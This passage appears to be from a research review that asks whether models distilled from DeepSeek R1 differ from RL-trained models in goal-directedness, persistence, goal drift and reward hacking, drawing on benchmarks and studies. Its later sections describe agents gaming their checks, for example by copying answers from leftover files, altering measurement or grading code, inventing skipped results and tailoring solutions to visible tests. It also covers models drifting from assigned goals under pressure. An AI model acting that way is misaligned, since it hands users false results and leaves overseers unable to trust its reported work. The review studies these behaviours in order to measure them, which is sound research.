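Everitt and colleagues also tried "thinking" models, but dropped them because they often made up the environment's replies, for example by requesting a measurement and then writing the reading themselves. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published results of the test on R1 or any model distilled from it.

An invented reading is hard to score because it could be a formatting problem, since the model may not be used to waiting for a reply, or a shortcut taken instead of finding out the real value. A new version of the test could halt the model's output after each command, insert the real reply, and count the invented replies separately. Excluding the affected runs would bias the comparison if the student invented replies more often than R1.

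The original tasks may also be too easy for strong models. A short online critique, *GDM paper*, points out that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scored over 95% and GPT-4 over 70%, so the test can't show whether later models are more goal-directed than Claude 3.7. This matters less for students, which can still fall short of a teacher that scores near 100%. The critique also objects that the method works only when a task splits cleanly into parts and the result of the whole can be calculated from results on the parts. This problem is harder to avoid because most programming or research tasks don't meet that condition.

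Question-and-answer benchmarks can give a rough measure of goal-directedness without an interactive environment. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains questions that combine a common-sense choice with one arithmetic operation. One question lists how many of each tool are in a garage and asks how many tools must go in a weatherproof cabinet for electrical items. The model also answers each step as a separate question, one asking which tools are electrical and the other naming those tools and asking how many there are. The share of questions for which it gets both steps right serves as a ceiling for its score on the combined questions. Dividing the combined score by this ceiling gives an approximate version of GD, since random guesses at a number would almost never be correct.

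The table applies this calculation to two students of R1 and two RL-trained models of the same sizes.

| Model | Both steps right separately (%) | Combined question right (%) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-distilled, 32B | 90.0 | 60.0 | 0.67 |
| SimpleRL, 32B | 93.9 | 66.7 | 0.71 |
| R1-distilled, 8B | 72.2 | 34.4 | 0.48 |
| SimpleRL, 8B | 56.7 | 25.0 | 0.44 |

The RL-trained model has the higher ratio at 32 billion parameters but the lower one at 8 billion. With only 180 test questions, differences of 0.04 could easily be due to chance. The comparison doesn't include R1, and neither student was distilled from SimpleRL, so the figures don't measure what was lost in distillation. But they provide no evidence that distillation greatly lowers the ratio.

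The ratio may not reflect goal-directedness at all. Alazraki and colleagues attribute the drop to unfamiliarity, because questions that mix the two kinds of reasoning are rare in training data and models tend to answer them using only the neurons they use for mathematics. If so, combining steps is a separate skill that tests of the individual steps miss. People without special expertise showed no such drop, getting both steps right 78.9% of the time and the combined questions right 82.8% of the time. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found a similar gap in many models and reports that it does not always disappear in reasoning models, a group that included R1. Everitt and colleagues checked for this problem by reading the logs and found that models nearly always had the right idea of how the subtasks fit together. Anyone testing a 7-billion-parameter student would need to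 check its logs too.

Effort can also be compared directly, as Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) did in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*. They joined 250 pairs of unrelated mathematics problems and tested whether models spend as many reasoning tokens on a pair as on its two problems separately. Most of the ten models tested, which included four R1 students with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, did not. The idea resembles counting measurements per block, but the published statistic uses absolute differences. If two problems take 1,000 and 2,000 tokens separately, a model that spends 2,400 on the pair gets the same 20% deviation as one that spends 3,600. Only the lower figure would suggest slacking, so a test of goal-directedness should keep the sign of the difference. It should also check accuracy, because fewer tokens could mean greater efficiency.

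The capability-conditioned score is the fairest available measure for comparing a 671-billion-parameter teacher with a 7-billion-parameter student. It measures each model's performance against the best its own capabilities allow, and it needs only the models' outputs. It works only on tasks where the student scores well above chance on every part.

### How well a goal predicts behavior

An older approach is to test whether assuming a system has a goal helps predict what it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that this usefulness is what justifies describing something as having goals. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, quantified it as maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

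In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Assume that getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. For each level of success the mouse could achieve, the method constructs the most random behavior that achieves it. This gives a family of policies:

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × its expected value)

β sets how strongly the policy favors better actions. At β = 0 the policy chooses at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always choosing the best action. The method finds the β that best predicts the mouse's actual choices and measures how much better that prediction is than a coin toss.

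Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best fit is β = log 2, which predicts the same 80%. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Choosing at random gives log 0.5 = −0.69, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

MEG does not separate goal-directedness from capability. A mouse that always follows its nose, but whose nose is right only 80% of the time, scores 0.19. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition it would score 1, because it does everything its sense of smell allows. MEG also falls when a goal becomes easier to reach, since success is then weaker evidence of trying. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid, the scores of optimal policies fell.

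A researcher could calculate MEG for both R1 and a student in a small block world, but R1 would tend to score higher just because it is more skilled. For open-ended text, the calculation may well be intractable, because it requires running many alternative policies in the environment. Using the text itself as the target doesn't help, because with a flexible enough set of goals, any system that always writes the same output looks perfectly directed at writing it. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference takes them to different parts of the environment. A student's early mistake could have that effect.

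Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a measure that was easier to compute. They ask whether a policy looks more like one that is nearly optimal for some reward function or like one drawn at random. The score is the probability of drawing the policy from the near-optimal group divided by the probability of drawing it at random. If both kinds of policy are equally common, a classifier can estimate this ratio. For example, if it gives an 80% chance that a policy came from the near-optimal group, the score is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

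One experiment used 10,000 small decision problems, each with ten states and four actions. Half were solved for a reward function, and the rest were given random policies. The best clue for telling the two kinds of policy apart was whether the policy stayed in place. Policies that scored as more goal-directed stayed in place less often and kept more states within reach. Another version compares policies for sparse rewards, which only a few states provide, with policies for rewards spread over all states, on the idea that sparse rewards require planning further ahead.

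Xu and Rivera applied this version to language models. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on school mathematics problems, computing the loss on either one random token per example or every token. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations distinguished the two kinds of model. It also correctly ranked models fine-tuned on a different mathematics dataset, with one-token training as the sparsest, then ten-token, then all-token.

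This method would assume the answer if it were applied to R1 and its students. The training signal is dense in SFT and sparse in outcome-based RL, so a classifier that treats sparse training as goal-directed would rate the RL-trained model as more goal-directed however it behaved. The activations of a 671-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter one also have different dimensions, so a classifier trained on one can't run on the other without modification. The behavioral version avoids both problems, but the student's weaker skills would still make its policy look less like an optimal one.

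Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. In a maze with no cheese, a mouse that wanders at random behaves like one looking for cheese. Even when there is cheese, the mouse's goal could be that piece, any food, or food within a minute, and the same behavior may fit all three. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measuring capability first, as Everitt and colleagues do, could in theory handle some odd cases. But they conclude that a goal-directedness score describes only how well a formal model fits a system.

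A comparison between teacher and student avoids part of this objection because it requires only the same measure for both models, not a final account of what goals are. But the choice of goal can still favor one of them. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may train models to keep answers short or finish promptly, which conflicts with taking many careful measurements. A student with a stronger habit of finishing quickly would score lower on tower height, though it might be pursuing a different mix of goals just as effectively, so the result supports a claim only about the assigned goal.

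### Looking for the plan inside the model

A model may take a wrong turn because it has stopped pursuing its goal or because its internal representation of where things are is wrong, and behavior alone can't show which. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to distinguish the two by decoding that representation from the network. They studied one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved towards a goal square in grids of 7×7 to 15×15 squares. The model saw the whole grid as text, and a standard search algorithm computed the best moves for comparison.

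On 7×7 grids, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on 15×15 grids. The model was also less accurate when there were more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a familiar layout. In grids with a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned from games that keys matter.

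These tests are more useful than raw accuracy for comparing R1 with a student, because each model serves as its own control. If a student solves a grid reliably until a useless key appears, lack of navigation skill can't explain the change. A related test replaces the task and checks whether the model's actions change with it. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) found that as SFT went on, models attended less to the task description, and in many settings they increasingly continued with actions that didn't suit the new task. This fits the worry that imitation teaches a model to continue a pattern without pursuing a goal. But the study ran RL on only one model, Qwen3-4B, so it can't establish that SFT is generally worse than RL in this respect.

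To find out how the model represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small networks that predict a fact from another network's activations. Given the activations just before the model started reasoning, a probe identified the contents of about 70% of squares. It usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions, but was less reliable on walls. The researchers then worked out the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Such mistakes are consistent with a model heading for its goal with a faulty map.

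The evidence is suggestive but not strong. The model's moves agreed with the real grid more often than with the decoded map, so the errors in the map come partly from the probe rather than the model. Some wrong moves will also match a slightly displaced map by chance. The fit improved when the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the model and the goal, but allowing more positions also makes a match easier.

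Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves together. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time from activations before the reasoning and 66.5% from activations after it, against 25% for guessing. It got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time from the earlier activations, against about 0.1% for guessing. The network therefore contains some information about later moves, but it is less clear whether the model uses it. The researchers replaced activations with those from a grid where the model or the goal was elsewhere. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer.

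Researchers can run the behavioral half of this study on R1 and its students without changes. They can also train probes on these models, because DeepSeek published the weights, but the results would be hard to compare. R1 has far more activations for a probe to use, and a probe that poorly recovers the student's internal map of the grid would explain fewer of the student's mistakes. The student would then look less goal-directed because of the probe. Each model would need its own probes, trained on the same grids and checked against probes trained on shuffled labels. The comparison would also have to use grids on which the probes work about equally well for both models.

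## Does a distilled model persist with a goal as long as a reinforcement-learned one?

Researchers use "persistence" for at least four different things, and a student could match its teacher on one and fall short on another.

| Kind of persistence | Test | Result that counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trying again after a setback | Building a tower that collapses partway | Height of the tower |
| Continuing when each further effort helps less | Measuring one block repeatedly with a noisy instrument | Number of measurements |
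| Keeping a goal under pressure to switch | Managing a simulated fund with two conflicting goals | Share of money in the wrong stocks |
| Carrying out many steps without a mistake | Keeping a running total | Number of steps before the success rate drops below 50% |

Carrying out many steps without a mistake is closer to a capability than to a propensity, because a model can try hard and still make arithmetic errors. But a model's reliability over many steps limits how long it can pursue any goal, and this is the kind of persistence for which there is the most evidence about distilled models.

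### Setbacks and diminishing returns

Everitt and colleagues ran both block tests alongside their main tasks. In the tower test, the model has to stack 15 blocks, but the tower falls when it reaches a preset height. The model can then give up or start again. Models with higher capability-conditioned scores generally rebuilt more, although the Gemini models didn't fit the pattern.

The measurement test is the Height Estimation subtask, in which the model can stop measuring at any time. For a 9 cm block, a second reading cuts the typical error from 0.9 to 0.64 cm, but a tenth cuts it only from 0.30 to 0.28 cm. Psychologists use similar tasks, in which the same reward requires more and more work. They also give people anagrams, some with no solution, and record how long they keep trying. Unsolvable problems would suit a comparison of R1 with its students, because DeepSeek removed R1's failed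 attempts from the students' training data. But a more capable model may detect sooner that a problem has no solution, and stopping then would not show a lack of persistence.

A high measurement count does not always mean persistence. Everitt and colleagues found that weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the measurement command, so they compared medians, which a few looping runs hardly affect. If nine runs take 5 measurements each and one takes 100, the median is 5 and the mean is 14.5. The median would still be misleadingly high for a model that loops in most of its runs.

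Long reasoning has the same problem. A model may write 30,000 tokens because it is trying new approaches or because it is repeating itself. Persistence with a goal depends on progress, so the model should change its approach when an attempt fails and stop when it has what it needs. One way to check would be to make the height readings exact. A model whose goal is an accurate height should stop after a few identical readings, while a looping model would continue.

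Imitation can also weaken a model's habit of correcting itself. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on self-distillation, in which a model imitates a copy of itself that is given the solution. The copy doesn't use words of doubt such as "wait" or "perhaps", presumably because it already has the answer. Models trained this way write shorter reasoning and become worse at correcting their own mistakes. R1's students, by contrast, learned from a teacher that had to find the answers itself, so their traces contain doubts and corrections.

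### How many steps can a model carry out?

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more of these words and must reply with the running total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the total is 57. If the next two are "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), the total becomes −39.

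Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened before, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing H steps without a mistake is *p* multiplied by itself H times. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate *s* gives the horizon length:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With *s* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, H is 0.693 / 0.01005, or about 69 steps. With *p* = 0.999, it is about 693. A teacher that makes one mistake in 1,000 steps can therefore work ten times as long as a student that makes one in 100, even if both are equally committed to the goal. A fair comparison on long tasks would first measure each model's accuracy on single steps. A student with 99% accuracy should last about 69 steps, so one that lasts only 20 has some other problem.

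Real models did much worse over many turns than their first-step accuracy suggests. Sinha and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 models, giving them one word per turn and allowing no written reasoning. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95% per turn.

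The models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers or adding two numbers when that was the whole task, but they struggled to keep track of the total while doing both. A capability-conditioned score with lookup and addition as its subtasks would count this as weak goal-directedness, though it seems more natural to say that the models lost track of a number.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

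The models' accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories with different shares of wrong answers and measured the models' accuracy at turn 100. Even with a completely correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduces it. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, and larger models were no less prone to it.

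Their explanation is that training to predict text teaches a model to continue in the same way, so a history full of mistakes is likely to lead to more. This fits the worry about imitation. A student that makes mistakes early would do worse afterwards because it imitates them, even if it still has the skill to do each step.

The effect may also matter outside arithmetic. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of language-model agents on three benchmarks and estimate that earlier mistakes led to repeated ones in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These figures are rough, because whether a step was a mistake is often a matter of judgment.

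Self-conditioning disappeared when the Qwen3 models used thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. RL may have made the models focus less on continuing the context and more on succeeding at the task. Or the models may benefit from the chat format, which deletes the reasoning from earlier turns so that they work on each turn afresh.

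### Is reinforcement learning the reason?

Alibaba distilled most of the Qwen3 models, though Sinha and colleagues describe them as trained with RL. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), only the two flagships, with 32 and 235 billion parameters, went through the full four-stage process, which includes two stages of RL. Alibaba trained the other six, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters, by ordinary distillation and then on-policy distillation from a flagship.

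Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the three smaller ones are distilled. The paper reports that Qwen3 thinking models in general escape self-conditioning. If that holds for the three distilled models, a model doesn't need RL of its own to keep its earlier mistakes from leading to new ones, though it might still need a teacher that had RL. The result also doesn't carry over directly to R1's students, because the Qwen3 students practiced on text they wrote themselves, including their mistakes, while R1's students trained only on text their teacher wrote.

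RL also doesn't seem to be enough to prevent self-conditioning. Qwen3 models self-condition when a user switches off thinking, which doesn't change their parameters. If Qwen3-32B follows this pattern, its RL did not prevent self-conditioning when it answered directly. But RL may have taught the model to focus on the task only when it reasons first, since Alibaba's first RL stage trained the thinking mode.

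Some evidence suggests that deleting the earlier reasoning matters. The Qwen3 models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier turns, and showing a Gemma model only its most recent turns also reduced self-conditioning. Gemma models that reasoned step by step still self-conditioned, but Sinha and colleagues had to leave the models' earlier reasoning, including its mistakes, in the context. The Gemma and Qwen3 tests therefore differ in both training and format. Leaving flawed reasoning in the context of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B would help separate the two. If both models began to self-condition, the format had been preventing it. If only the distilled Qwen3-14B did, RL would look more important, although the difference in size would remain a confound.

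Sinha and colleagues also compare DeepSeek-V3 with R1 on a test where the model receives all the words in a single turn. They measure the most words each model can add up correctly at least 80% of the time. V3 failed with two words when it had to answer immediately, while R1 managed over 100. Much of this gap may come from letting R1 write down intermediate sums, since written reasoning helped models a great deal on this test. Sinha and colleagues report, though, that R1 still did substantially better than V3.

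V3 and R1 share a base model, which makes this a better comparison than most, but it doesn't isolate the effect of RL. DeepSeek made R1 by adding one more round of RL to Dev3, a largely distilled model that might already have added up as many words as R1. Running the same test on Dev3 would show how much the last round of RL contributed. The test could also be run unchanged on the six models distilled from R1.

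### Keeping a goal under pressure

A model can carry out every step correctly and still drift to another goal. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. News reports and emails then put pressure on the model to pursue the opposite goal, such as higher profits, without ever instructing it to switch. Some stocks suited one goal and some the other, so the model's trades showed which goal it was following.

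The drift score is the share of available money that the model invests in the right stocks without pressure, minus the share it invests in them under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. Because the score compares each model with itself, poor trading skill alone doesn't produce a high score.

Arike and colleagues tested two Claude 3.5 models, GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini, none of which is a reasoning model. All four drifted when the prompt only stated the goal, with scores from 0.25 to 0.93. They drifted much less when told to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other one.

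In a harder version, the model first had to pursue the opposite goal temporarily. For example, it had to make profits until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. Models drifted more when this temporary phase was longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with temporary phases of over 90,000 tokens. Models failed to sell the old stocks more often than they failed to buy the right new ones.

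To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with equally long meaningless filler. Drift mostly fell well below its earlier level, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the models' earlier responses with random strings, drift grew with the number of such responses. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their past behavior, much as in self-conditioning, although most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant.

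### Drift inherited from a weaker agent

Newer models resist the pressure but can still drift when they continue from another model's history. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the fund simulation with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. None drifted more than slightly over 30 steps under pressure to abandon profits. The researchers then had each model take over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted for 30 steps, with the original goal still stated in the system prompt.

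Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually continued the drift. The reasoning models resisted it better, but the thinking versions of Claude and Gemini often identified the right goal without fully returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder test where GPT-4o-mini had first pursued a temporary goal for 32 steps. In that test, the other models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they already held.

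A model's earlier actions could also lead it to pursue the wrong goal. In another test, a model pursued profits for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to ask for lower emissions. Without thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, whereas with thinking it usually switched. Continuing to pursue profits was a failure of persistence in the sense used here, because the model's goal was now to lower emissions.

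Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the same model with or without extended thinking, so a difference in training can't explain this result. As with Qwen3, writing out the reasoning seems to provide at least part of the protection. Qwen3-235B is one of the two flagships that Alibaba trained with RL, yet without extended reasoning it was among the models most prone to inherit drift. However, thinking made little difference for Claude in the tests with a temporary goal.

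R1's students also reason before they answer, so they may have some of the same protection, but Menon and colleagues tested none of them. Their tests suggest comparing a student with R1 by having both models continue the same histories, some correct and some that have drifted from the goal. If each model continued only its own history, a student that made an early mistake would have a worse example to copy than R1 would.

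### Learning from a teacher's actions alone

The evidence so far concerns existing models, but in *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained students on long tasks and varied what the students copied. The main teacher was Qwen3.6-27B, and the students were Qwen3-32B and a thinking version of Qwen3-4B. The tasks came from AppWorld, where an agent operates everyday apps for a user, and SWE-bench Verified, where it fixes problems in real software.

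For AppWorld, the teacher attempted 90 training tasks three times each, and the students trained on all 270 runs, successful or not. In one version, each turn contained an empty space for reasoning followed by the teacher's action, and only the action counted in the loss. A penalty on unrelated text, such as mathematics and chat, kept the student close to its original behavior. During testing, the student wrote its own reasoning in that space.

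Other versions included the teacher's full reasoning or a summary of it placed just before the action. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved and the average number of turns per task.

| Student | Trained to copy | AppWorld solved (%) | Turns | SWE-bench solved (%) | Turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | Nothing | 7.3 | 13.6 | 2.7 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Actions | 17.9 | 16.8 | 5.5 | 58.0 |
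| Qwen3-4B | Full reasoning and actions | 29.2 | 23.7 | 3.9 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Summaries and actions | 34.5 | 23.1 | 15.1 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Nothing | 11.5 | 12.9 | 5.8 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Actions | 25.4 | 13.8 | 14.3 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Full reasoning and actions | 27.8 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Summaries and actions | 29.8 | 16.4 | 21.7 | 48.1 |

Copying actions alone more than doubled both students' success on AppWorld. With a stronger teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, success rose to 35.1% for the smaller student and 44.4% for the larger one. These students saw none of the teacher's reasoning and still became better at finishing long tasks, which counts against the idea that imitation teaches only the appearance of purposeful reasoning.

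Length is a poor measure of persistence here too. On SWE-bench, the untrained Qwen3-4B usually failed and stopped after about 10 turns. After it was trained to imitate full reasoning, it worked for 63 turns on average, but its success rate rose only from 2.7% to 3.9%, and it ran out of its token budget in 44% of runs. Training on summaries instead gave it four times the 3.9% success rate in fewer turns.

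The wording of the reasoning is no better a guide. In the opening turns on AppWorld, 98% of the untrained Qwen3-4B's reasoning passages contained "wait". After training on full reasoning, only 5% did, and the student began most passages in the teacher's words. After training on actions, 90% still did. The student trained on full reasoning solved more AppWorld tasks than the one trained on actions, even though it rarely wrote "wait".

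Both students could already reason at length before this training, and Qwen3-32B had been trained with RL. So the experiment shows that imitation can extend a reasoning model's work to longer tasks, but not that it can produce persistence in a base model. Kopiczko and colleagues also didn't train the same students with RL on these tasks. The teacher solved 60.7% of AppWorld tasks, still far more than either student, and we can't tell from success rates alone how much of that gap comes from weaker skills and how much from giving up or drifting off task.

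## Does reinforcement learning raise reward hacking, and do students inherit it?

A model can persist with a task and still reward hack, exploiting a flaw in how its work is checked instead of doing the work. In RL, a solution that exploits the flaw earns the same reward as an honest one, so training makes both more likely. A student learns from its teacher's traces instead of from reward. It picks up cheating only if those traces lead it to, so we might expect students to hack less than RL-trained models. Experiments confirm that RL can lead models to hack, but only in some models and training setups. They also show that a few bad traces can give a student a tendency to cheat that barely shows before further training.

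### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (ICML, 2026), Thaman tested 13 models, including DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, as agents that could run commands, execute Python, and read and write files. Each model got a task description and had 15 minutes to produce the required files. The prompt did not mention cheating or monitoring.

The tasks belong to four families, each with six steps. Models do the steps separately or in chains, where later steps use the output of earlier ones. The table gives the exploit rates of the two DeepSeek models.

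| Task family | What the model must do | V3 (%) | R1-Zero (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data Pipeline | Clean raw records and train a simple prediction model on them | 0.4 | 12.1 |
| Log Forensics | Find the cause of a fault in a large log and write a script that fixes it | 0.8 | 14.0 |
| Performance Optimization | Make a program faster without changing its results | 0.7 | 15.8 |
| Multi-file Reconstruction | Rebuild a dataset from scattered pieces and repair its errors | 0.5 | 13.5 |
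| Overall | | 0.6 | 13.9 |

Every run gets two scores, one for correctness and one for exploits. To score correctness, a program that the model can't access recomputes the answer and compares it with the model's. To detect exploits, fixed rules search the log of the model's commands and file changes for six behaviors: using answers left in nearby files, altering the measurement code, skipping required steps and inventing their results, satisfying the format of a check without the content, tailoring a solution to the visible tests, and disrupting the grading. A run can count as both correct and an exploit, for example when a model copies the right answer from a leftover file. Thaman reviewed 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed exploits.

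R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate of the 13 models, followed by OpenAI's o3 at 11.8%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had no exploits. V3 and R1-Zero completed similar shares of the tasks correctly (77.8% and 81.2%), so a difference in overall skill probably doesn't explain the gap in their exploit rates.

Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same opportunities to cheat. An honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including from 0.6% to 3.9% for V3, from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero, and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Exploits became much more common once chains reached five steps, the shortest length that includes a step whose result the model can't check for itself.

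This effect of difficulty complicates comparing R1 with a student. A standard task may be as hard for a 7-billion-parameter student as the harder version is for R1. The student might then exploit the check more often because it can't find an honest solution, or less often because it can't find the exploit either. Researchers could separate these effects by choosing tasks for each model so that both solve theirs honestly at the same rate, and by measuring how often each model finds the exploit when told to look for one.

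Exploit rates depend on the environment as well as the model. When Thaman hid the leftover files, protected the grading code and made other changes, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly moved (83.2% before and 82.8% after). Exploit rates from different benchmarks therefore aren't comparable.

### What else differs between V3 and R1-Zero

Thaman describes V3's later training as focused on SFT and treats the gap as strong evidence that RL-dominated training is associated with more reward hacking, but cautions that the comparison doesn't isolate RL. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek also used RL on V3, after first training DeepSeek-V3-Base with SFT. The comparison is therefore between a model post-trained with both SFT and RL and R1-Zero, which was post-trained with RL alone.

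R1-Zero also had no training in being helpful or harmless, and it follows instructions poorly. On IFEval, which tests whether responses obey explicit instructions, it scored 46.6%, compared with 71.7% for Dev1, which had only SFT, and 83.3% for the finished R1. R1-Zero's main type of exploit in Thaman's test was skipping required steps, which a model that often disregards instructions might do without aiming at the score. Thaman's rules are supposed to count only behavior that plausibly targets the score, but Thaman applies them to logs of actions, which don't record why a model skipped a step. Part of the 13.9% could therefore be due to R1-Zero's lack of other training rather than to RL.

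R1-Zero's RL also gave it little practice at these exploits. It answered each question in one response and had no access to the program that checked the answer. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning problems because models tend to exploit them during large-scale RL. R1-Zero could have learned to write code that passed a weak set of tests, but it couldn't edit the tests or invent the results of an earlier step. If RL caused its high rate of exploits, it must have done so by teaching something more general, such as a habit of aiming for whatever the check accepts. The benchmark doesn't test whether R1-Zero has such a habit.

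Thaman finds a similar pattern at other companies. OpenAI's GPT-4o had an exploit rate of 0.9%, while OpenAI's four reasoning models ranged from 6.8% to 11.8%. But these models differ in many ways besides RL. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate, 88.5%, with no detected exploits on the standard tasks, so an agent can succeed often without frequently exploiting its tasks. Models trained by RL from one shared base would be a better test than any of these pairs.

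The 13 models include neither R1 nor any of its distilled students. R1's additional training could have brought its cheating rate much closer to V3's than to R1-Zero's, so we can't tell from the 13.9% figure how often R1 cheats.

### Do the reported rates fit the sample?

Thaman gave each model ten instances of each task family and counted each of the six steps as one observation. That makes 60 observations per family, or 240 in all, plus 35 chains. One exploit in 60 observations is a rate of 1.7%, but V3's four family rates are all between 0.4% and 0.8%. Even if the chains are divided among the families, the lowest possible nonzero rate is about 1.4%. A rate that rounds to 0.4% requires at least 223 observations in a family.

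The overall figures have a related problem. Thaman's 95% confidence interval for V3 runs from 0.1% to 2.6%, which matches two exploits in 275 observations. But two in 275 is 0.7%, not the reported 0.6%, and two exploits can't produce nonzero rates in four families. Repeated runs or weighting might explain the mismatch, but the paper describes neither. Thaman plans to release the logs, which should resolve it.

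Thaman reports that 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was an efficient way to work. The paper also describes its sample reasoning traces inconsistently, as verbatim in the main text but as synthetic reconstructions in the appendix.

The statistical tests also treat all observations as independent. The six steps in each instance share data and a setting, so a model that finds an exploitable file in one step may well find it in the next. In the extreme case where all six steps always have the same outcome, the 240 steps would amount to 40 independent observations. R1-Zero would then have about six exploits and V3 none, and the *p*-value for the difference would be about 0.03, compared with the value below 0.005 that Thaman reports.

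A gap of 13 percentage points would probably hold up under a more careful analysis, if the underlying counts are sound. The small rates and the differences between families deserve little weight. The runs also come from a single pair of models, so no number of them can show how RL affects reward hacking in general.

### Training models on checks they can exploit

Comparing a model with itself before and after RL removes most of these confounds. Yudelson and Ivanov did this in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* with two open models, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They trained both on varied programming tasks with flawed checks, without telling the models about the flaws. Both reliably learned to exploit them. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning often included an explicit statement that it was going to cheat, but Kimi's never did in the runs the researchers read.

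The trained models also cheated more often in environments they had not trained on, including a chess game against a much stronger program. But they put little effort into it, often stopping after the first exploit they tried, even when it failed. In one maze task, a model could search the files for the code that calculated its reward and exploit it. The models rarely searched, though they succeeded when they did.

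Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a collection of tricks and a mild tendency to use them, rather than a general drive for reward. A small penalty on long responses may also have discouraged exploration. Either way, the models became much more likely to cheat without becoming persistent in pursuit of a high score. So if R1 turned out to hack more than its students, that alone would not mean it was more goal-directed.

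The behavior also stayed fairly narrow. After training, both models scored about zero on six tests of wider misconduct, such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, except for one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training too. Yudelson and Ivanov then told the models during training never to cheat. Cheating fell but soon rose again, because it still earned more reward.

RL does not always increase reward hacking. *Investigating reward hacking*, a report from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes repeated attempts to produce hacking in Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers varied the exploits, the number of turns and the training settings, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for exploits. Even the slow rise they measured overstated the hacking, because some honest but faulty solutions also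 passed the weaker checks.

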